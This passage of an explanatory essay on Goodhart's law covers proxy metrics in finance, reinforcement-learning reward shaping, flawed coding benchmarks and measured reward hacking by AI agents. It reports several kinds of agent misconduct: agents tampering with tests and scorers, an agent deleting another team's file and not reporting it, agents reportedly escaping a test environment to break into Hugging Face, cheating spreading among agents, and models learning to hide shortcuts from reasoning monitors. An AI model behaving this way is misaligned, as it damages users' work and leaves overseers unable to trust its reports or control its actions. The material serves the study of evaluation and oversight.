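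Both the manipulation-proof measure and the Sharpe ratio also favour Capital Decimation Partners before a crash. With ρ = 3, the fund's 96 monthly returns give it a manipulation-proof score of about 32% a year, compared with about 9% for the S&P 500. If the fund lost 70% the next month, that score would fall to about −31%, while its Sharpe ratio would still be 0.92. The manipulation-proof measure is therefore much better than the Sharpe ratio at penalising a crash once it is in the record.

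The doubt ratio, which a group led by Brown proposed in 2010, is one way to look for trouble earlier. It estimates how strongly investors would have to dislike risk to reject a fund's record, and an extreme value is suspicious. Rácz approximates it as twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus 1. Brown's group found doubt ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 funds, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those 34.

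The insurance seller's clean record has a doubt ratio of about 340, so this test would flag it. Capital Decimation Partners would pass easily, with a ratio of about 20 compared with about 15 for the S&P 500. The test detects implausibly smooth returns, but a fund can carry a large crash risk while its monthly returns vary as much as an ordinary fund's.

Investors can learn more by asking what the fund owns and calculating how much it would lose if the market fell by 20% or 30%. For Capital Decimation Partners, this calculation would have revealed the danger from the first trade. Lo also invented a second fund that is harder to assess. It sells no options, but it trades shares in 500 companies in a way that produces the same returns as selling puts. When one share fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. An investor who saw that trade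 could easily mistake it for bargain hunting. To find the risk, the investor would have to ask how the fund will trade as prices fall, because its current holdings do not show the shares it will buy then.

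## AI agents: scores that leave out finishing the task or doing it properly

Designers of AI agents (programs that take a series of actions to complete a task) often leave the rare event out of the score on purpose, because an agent can hardly learn from something it almost never experiences. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts one step at a time, and after each step the designer's software returns a score called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

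Suppose finishing a task takes ten correct turns in a row, with four options at each turn. An untrained agent that chooses at random will finish about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). If the designer uses the obvious reward, one point for finishing, every attempt before the first success earns zero, so the scores give the algorithm no basis for favoring better attempts. If the designer instead gives a point for each correct turn, the agent earns its first point after about four attempts and can learn the turns one by one.

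### The boat race

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, published by OpenAI in December 2016, describes the best-known failure of such a reward. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that an agent that hit targets would also finish the race.

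The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in a circle, timed to hit each target as it reappeared. It also caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

Among human players, the score was probably a reasonable guide to who raced well, since people playing a racing game generally try to finish. The agent had no reason to finish unless doing so raised its score. A study of human games could have found a high correlation between points and finishing and still not shown that a player could score highly without finishing.

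### When a frequent reward is safe

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out a condition under which extra rewards are harmless. One of their examples was an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

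Their solution, potential-based shaping, keeps the original reward and adds

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

The potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each state, such as how far around the course the boat is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The agent gains F when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it when it returns.

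Suppose γ is 1 and a boat circles through three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 1, 2 and 3. The table compares the shaping reward with an ordinary reward of one point per target.

| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Ordinary points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| C to A | 3 | 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Whole loop | | | 0 | +3 |

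In a 300-move game, a boat that circles throughout earns 300 ordinary points. A boat that hits 20 targets on its way around the course and gets 100 points for finishing earns only 120. With the shaping reward, circling earns nothing, and the boat has to finish to get the 100 points.

The same cancellation works with discounting. If γ is 0.9, the three shaping rewards are 0.8, 0.7 and −2.1. Discounted to the start of the loop, they add up to 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2.1 = −0.271. A boat that circles forever collects a total shaping reward of −0.271/(1 − 0.9³) = −1, which is minus the potential of its starting point. Every other route from A has the same total, as long as the potential is zero wherever the game can end, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once.

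The shaping reward therefore adds the same constant to every way of playing from a given start, which leaves their ranking unchanged, just as the couriers' ranking would have stayed the same if every courier had lost one parcel. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best policy with the shaping reward is also the best policy without it. They also proved that, for any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

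The guarantee covers only what the designer adds. If the original reward gives nothing for finishing, shaping preserves that mistake. The designer also needs a potential that reflects progress. This is easy to define on a race course but much harder for a task like repairing a large computer program, where nobody knows in advance which changes lead towards a good solution.

### Tests and maintainers' judgement

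Developers often use automated tests as a convenient substitute for judging the quality of a coding agent's work, both to compare agents and to reward them in training. The true outcome is whether the people who maintain the software would accept, or "merge", the agent's change. A change must usually pass the tests to be worth merging, but it must also work in cases the tests do not cover, leave other features intact and be readable enough for someone to modify later. Failing any one of these requirements can make a change useless even if it passes the tests, so its value is not simply the test result plus a score for the omitted part.

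METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

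The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that an agent whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The agents' test scores were still an average of 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

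Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that agents passed the tests on a little under 60% of problems, while maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%. METR's standard error does not include uncertainty about the human baseline, which comes from only 47 changes and could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 16 to 30 points, so error in the baseline could not account for the whole gap.

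Maintainers rejected some changes for their style, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Even when METR counted any change that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were still about half of their test scores.

Test scores also didn't reflect differences in code quality between models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of problems (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the other two models'. A team choosing among them by test score would have learned very little about which one wrote usable code.

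Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after comments, so these figures don't measure what the agents could have achieved with help. The problems were also small. Human solutions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks. METR also found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the result depends on which models are included, and the newest is now more than a year old.

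### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of implementation that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
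- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

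Some models also passed for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of them from memory. A rising score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

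METR had assumed that wrongly rejected changes were uncommon. It checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may come from a difference in what was assessed. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular agent's failed attempt was good enough to merge. Many of those attempts could have been poor even where the tests were unfair. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be nearly one in five.

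OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it had loopholes too. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes fixes for exploits that appeared in records of agents' work. The software that ran the test had left the project's full history of changes where an agent could read it. CAIS hid that history until grading and blocked network access.

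### How FrontierCode grades

The coding company Cognition tried to include the omitted part in the score with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

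The zero matters because a plain average would hide a single serious fault. Suppose a task has ten blockers, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average over the criteria is 95%, but it meets all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 14 blockers, the average is still 95%, but the chance of a mergeable change drops to 49%.

Besides using ordinary tests, graders run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty program, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the fault. Graders also limit which files an agent may change and by how much. A language model judges readability and design, so that part of the score is another proxy for the maintainers' opinion. To find gaps in the criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution.

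In one task, agents had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so a test of behaviour would have passed, but the maintainer treated the direct printing as a blocker. If somebody later changed where the new function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination.

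Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on 55% more projects than the previous version and has 43% more blocking criteria. It adds requirements that an agent should infer, such as fixing the same fault in a second place. The table gives each model's score at its best setting, alongside its score on the previous version.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall (points) |
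|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The two versions rank 24 of the 28 pairs of models the same way. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, which drops from third to sixth. The stricter version mostly changes the gaps between scores. Grok 4.7 was 7 points behind the leader on the old version and is 17 behind on the new one. Both versions put the same model first, but they could lead someone to different conclusions about whether a cheaper model is nearly as good.

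These percentages cannot be compared directly with METR's merge rates. A mergeable solution can lose marks for lesser faults, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass a test by tampering with it. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often this form of reward hacking happens in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which appeared at the start of December 2026. A model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these ordinary tasks cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free space in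 a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. According to Faisal, the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 ranked third on FrontierCode 2.0 at its launch, so a good coding score doesn't guarantee a low cheating rate.

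A low average can also hide a high rate on one kind of task. If an agent never cheated in 24 of the 25 scenarios but cheated in a fifth of its runs in the last one, its average would be 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that last scenario would see cheating far more often than the average.

### Why an average score hides rare cheating

Suppose an agent finishes 80% of its tasks and cheats in 1% of its runs. Even if every cheat counts as a success, removing them all lowers its score by only one point. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the score has a standard error of 1.8 points. Distinguishing a true success rate of 80% from one of 79% with reasonable confidence would take about 25,600 runs at each rate. Even if the change were detected, it would look like a decline, because the agent would score lower after it stopped cheating.

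The harm can be much larger than one point. In the next example, a finished task adds 1 point and a harmful shortcut subtracts 50, the same as a lost parcel does for the delivery firm.

| Agent | Finished tasks per 1,000 runs | Harmful shortcuts | Average score | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820 | 10 | 82% | 320 |
| B | 800 | 1 | 80% | 750 |

Agent A has the better score but is worth less than half as much. An evaluator can find this out only by counting the shortcuts separately and estimating the loss from each one. If the agent takes a shortcut in 1% of runs, an evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and has to inspect what the agent did in every run because shortcuts can't be identified from the score.

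Even a low rate of cheating produces many cases once a company uses the agent widely. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks and does 100,000 tasks a day will cheat about 800 times a day. Some of those cases may be serious. InternetUA describes an incident in July 2026 in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

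*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its environment. Cheating therefore makes the proxy a less accurate measure of ability, in addition to any direct damage it does.

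These calculations treat runs as independent, which may be badly wrong when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others.

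An event that looks rare in separate runs can therefore occur in clusters, much as different hedge funds lose money together in a crash. The instructions also matter. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which were the proxy, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy.

### Penalising what a model writes

Reading a model's reasoning can catch cheating that the score misses. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text often describes a shortcut before the model takes it. These descriptions are a proxy for the shortcuts, and they leave out any shortcut the model takes without writing about it.

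Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 runs and mentions it in its reasoning in 90 of them. Its developer then penalises every mention in training, and afterwards the model mentions 30 shortcuts and takes 60 silently. Somebody who reads the reasoning would see shortcuts fall by two thirds, although the total has fallen by only a tenth. The share of shortcuts that reader misses would rise from one in ten to two in three.

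A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average because it often fails, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.7. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.3, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training therefore favors continuing to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

Without the penalty, the written reasoning in this example predicts shortcuts fairly well, because the model gains nothing by not mentioning them. A penalty based on the actions themselves would also reduce the reward for shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention, as long as the developer had some other way to detect them.

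## When optimising an incomplete target makes the true outcome worse

Optimising an incomplete target led the boat to circle for points and made the Holsteins less fertile. The boat did not finish its race, but the cows became more profitable. Theory can explain much of this difference by treating reallocation and selection separately, because they make the true outcome worse under different conditions.

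### Reallocation under a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values L attributes of the world and an optimiser whose proxy counts only J of them, where J < L. A state of the world is a list of attribute levels, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The true outcome Y(s) rises when any attribute rises, and the proxy rises when any counted attribute rises. Resources are limited, so the optimiser can only reach states with C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute k has a lowest possible level, bₖ.

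Their Theorem 1 shows that if an optimiser settles at a final state s*, every omitted attribute k is at its minimum there (sₖ* = bₖ). If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the proxy, so s* would not be the final state.

The final state need not be bad, since the omitted attributes may matter little or have tolerable minimums. Theorem 2 gives the condition for a loss without limit. Pick any level u and consider the states that are both possible and worth at least u:

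{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and Y(s) ≥ u}.

Suppose this set is compact for every u, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is then either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings the true outcome down to u or lower, however low u is, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, an optimiser can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while the true outcome keeps returning to u or better.

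The proof of the first part uses the fact that a continuous proxy has a maximum on a compact set, here the set of states worth at least u. From the state at that maximum, the optimiser can still raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a counted one. Any state with a higher proxy value than the maximum lies outside the set, so it is worth less than u. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy ends up in those states.

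### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose a worker divides ten hours between two tasks, and the proxy counts only the hours spent on task 1. The table compares two ways the hours might create value, using natural logarithms.

| Hours on task 1 (counted) | Hours on task 2 (omitted) | Value if log h₁ + log h₂ | Value if h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 10 |
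| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 10 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 | 10 |

With logarithms, each task has diminishing returns. If a worker starts with one hour on task 1, following the proxy raises the value until the hours are evenly split, after which the value falls without limit. With simple addition, an hour is worth the same on either task, so moving it doesn't change the total.

The logarithmic case satisfies Theorem 2 if the attributes are s₁ = log h₁ and s₂ = log h₂. Neither attribute can exceed log 10, so if they add up to at least u, neither can be below u − log 10, and the set of such pairs is bounded. In the additive case, under the model, one attribute could fall without limit while the other rose by the same amount, so the set is an unbounded strip.

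The size of the loss also depends on how little time the worker can spend on the omitted task. If the worker has to spend at least six minutes on task 2, the logarithmic value cannot go below −0.01.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the trade-off using each attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra value gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the logarithmic case, sensitivity is 1/h, where h is the hours spent on a task. With nine hours on task 1 and one hour on task 2, more time adds value at a rate of 0.11 per hour on task 1 and 1 per hour on task 2, but time spent on task 1 still raises the proxy more. They prove that Theorem 2 holds if sensitivities fall towards zero as attributes rise, given some technical conditions.

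They also describe a website that recommends content. The true outcome is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the true outcome rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The final loss of 29% is serious, but it is limited because pushing an attribute below zero in this example would use up resources instead of freeing them.

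### Paying for one of several tasks

Economists had studied the same problem with human workers. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Their explanation depends on workers having several tasks, some of which are hard to measure.

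Suppose the worker in the example earns a salary, doesn't mind how the ten hours are divided, and agrees to an even split. If the employer adds a bonus for each hour on task 1, however small, the worker has a reason to move every hour there. The bonus might also persuade the worker to put in more hours. With 12 hours in total and six minutes left for task 2, the value is log 11.9 + log 0.1 = 0.17, still far below the even split's 3.22. With only six minutes on task 2, the worker would need to spend 250 hours on task 1 to match the even split.

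Holmstrom (2018) concludes that an employer can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the task, the employer can only pay less for the competing ones. An employer can also split the tasks between jobs. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of a teacher who has no duties besides mathematics and earns a bonus for scores, while a colleague earns a salary.

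A ranking may not reveal this kind of damage, as with the couriers' pay per parcel. Education Next considers a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. Scores would still closely match achievement, even though every school had lost three weeks of teaching.

### Selection when the errors are normal

Selection doesn't change the items themselves, so it does harm only by picking the wrong ones. The proxy P equals the true outcome Y plus an error X, so P = Y + X. The error is the omitted component S with its sign reversed, X = −S.

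Let a be the variance of Y, b the variance of X and c their covariance, and suppose that X averages zero and Y averages μ. If Y and X are jointly normal, the expected goal is a straight-line function of the proxy, with slope Cov(Y, P)/Var(P). Since P = Y + X, the numerator is a + c and the denominator is a + b + 2c:

expected Y given P = μ + (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × (P − μ).

If the error is independent of the goal, c is zero and the slope is a/(a + b). If their variances are also equal, an item's expected goal value is half as far above average as its proxy score. The expected goal value always rises with the proxy score, but by less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this case to describe the regressional type of Goodhart's law.

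Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They show that if the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still grows without limit as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. They call this outcome benign because the goal keeps growing even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items approaches zero.

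The slope is negative if c is below −a, which is possible only when the variance b is greater than the variance a. This was true of the delivery firm's five couriers. With a = 1,800 and c = −2,200, the slope is −400/800 = −0.5, so each extra delivery was associated with 0.5 less net value.

### What heavy-tailed errors change

Selection can fail even when the error is independent of the goal, if a few errors are very large. Suppose the goal is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In one case, every item has a normal error with variance 1. In the other, the proxy is exact for 99% of items, and the remaining 1% have normal errors with variance 100. The overall error variance is 1 in both cases, so the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 in both.

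| Proxy score | Expected goal, ordinary errors | Expected goal, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

Up to a score of 3, the proxy with rare errors is by far the better guide to the true outcome. But true values of 5 are so rare that an item scoring 5 almost certainly has a large error and a true value near the average. Testing the proxy only on ordinary items would not reveal this.

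The rare errors in this example are still normally distributed, so the expected goal eventually rises again, by about 0.01 for each extra point of proxy. It does not recover if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy tail, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal among items above a proxy cutoff returns to the overall average as the cutoff rises. They call this "catastrophic", although it means only that selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

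El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the expected goal first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to the average. During the fall, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the selected items. The correlation is negative because an item with a lower goal needs a larger error to pass the cutoff, and power-law errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more.

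If the error is not independent of the goal, selecting for a high proxy can make the goal worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a goal that is never negative, with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the goal is smallest. If the smallest possible error is 1, the expected goal when the proxy exceeds a high cutoff m is about 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b here means a lighter tail. At a cutoff of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5. The lighter tail does more harm in this example, so a tail's thickness alone does not determine the damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another case in which the expected goal falls without limit.

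### How a rare large loss fits

Until a crash occurs, the record of a fund that sells crash insurance greatly overstates its expected return, because it leaves out the expected cost of crashes. Whether such missing losses distort a ranking of funds depends on what the losses are correlated with.

If a loss is equally likely to hit any item, whatever its proxy score, the expected true outcome still rises one for one with the proxy. But if the hidden expected loss is independent of the true outcome, an item with an expected loss of 10 scores 10 points higher than an equally valuable item without one. Items with the largest hidden losses then fill the top of the ranking. Selling insurance is closer to the second case, because buyers pay more for cover against a larger loss.

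El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the goal's own distribution may determine how much harm optimising the proxy does. If the proxy has no extreme values but the goal is occasionally very low, the large positive errors come from those low values of the goal. They call this speculative, because the goal and the error are then related and their main theorems do not apply.

### Limiting how far a model moves

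Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human preferences. They first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained language models give to each output and is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

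Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the original model can't prevent failure when the errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's outputs score above x with probability 1/x³. A new model that scores at least 1,000 on 1% of its answers raises the average score by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A model that scores at least a million on one answer in 100,000 achieves the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By comparison, raising the average of a normal distribution by ten standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

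They then tested two reward models. On random text and on text from a language model, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but producing the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it does not rule out larger errors.

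Light tails don't guarantee safety either. In one of their counterexamples, the goal is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for items whose goal is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The proxy is right on average at every level of the goal. But extremely high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre items, because only those have errors, so the expected goal at those scores falls back to zero.

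### Measured overoptimisation in 2022 and 2023

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the true outcome changes as optimisation gets stronger. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against these proxies.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed

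- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 148 answers and return to its starting level at about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Independent normal errors cannot fully explain the drop in the gold score, because with those errors alone the score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the drop to the extremal type of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.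 Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the errors were related to the goal.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, also from 2022, reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach the same divergence. These figures are for models from the GPT-3 era. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

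Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and paired each true reward with proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That percentage depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it does not estimate the risk in real applications.

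A comment on *Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post about when Goodhart's law should apply, gives a geometric example of how optimising a proxy can first raise the true outcome and then lower it. The true outcome is x + y, the proxy is x, and the available points lie in the disc x² + y² ≤ 2. An optimiser that starts at (0, 1) can move straight to the right until it reaches the edge at (1, 1), which raises the true outcome from 1 to 2. After that, it can increase x only by moving down along the edge. It ends at (1.41, 0), where the true outcome has fallen to 1.41.

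METR's 2026 comparison of coding agents shows a milder gap than these curves: maintainers' scores rose, but more slowly than test scores. However, it compares different models rather than following one model as training on the tests intensifies.

### Stopping early

In the disc example, the ideal policy is to stop at (1, 1). Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase. The optimiser stops when

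gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × steepness of the proxy.

The angle between x and x + y is 45 degrees, whose sine is 0.71. Inside the disc, each unit of movement adds 1 to x. At (1, 1) the rate drops to 0.71, so the rule stops the optimiser there, at the best point. If the developer wrongly assumed an angle of at most 30 degrees, the optimiser would go past the best point, and the true outcome would fall from 2 to 1.93.

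The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could start to fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising. If the true outcome had been x itself, stopping at (1, 1) would have fallen 29% short of the best result.

Maier, Maier and David doubt in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers can know when to stop optimising. They argue that a general-purpose AI's true goal is impossible to write down, so nobody can measure how its errors are distributed or predict the point where further optimisation makes the true outcome worse. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default and call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise such systems.

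Their argument is strongest where nobody can check the true outcome. Where people can judge a sample of results, as in OpenAI's work, they can track the true outcome during optimisation and stop when it falls. But this check can miss a rare loss, because a small sample may contain no example of it. The default is also hard to establish from the theorems, because they cover particular distributions and do not show how often each one occurs.

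Penalising KL divergence seems to work no better than stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by changing the proxy as the world changes. At each step, the proxy should count the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the ten-hour example, a worker who spends nine hours on task 1 and one hour on task 2 should follow a proxy that counts only task 2 until the split is even.

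Each step improves the true outcome under two main assumptions. The optimiser must not waste resources, so it can lower an omitted attribute only to raise a counted one. It must also move slowly enough for the person to change the proxy before the ordering of sensitivities changes. Without the first assumption, the optimiser could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

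The person also has to know which omitted attribute has become most valuable. US dairy breeders, for example, added fertility to their index only after it had declined for decades.

For language models, the equivalent is to collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They assume that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. The calculation must fail beyond some number of rounds, because it predicts that the gain grows without limit as k increases.

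### Protecting what the proxy leaves out

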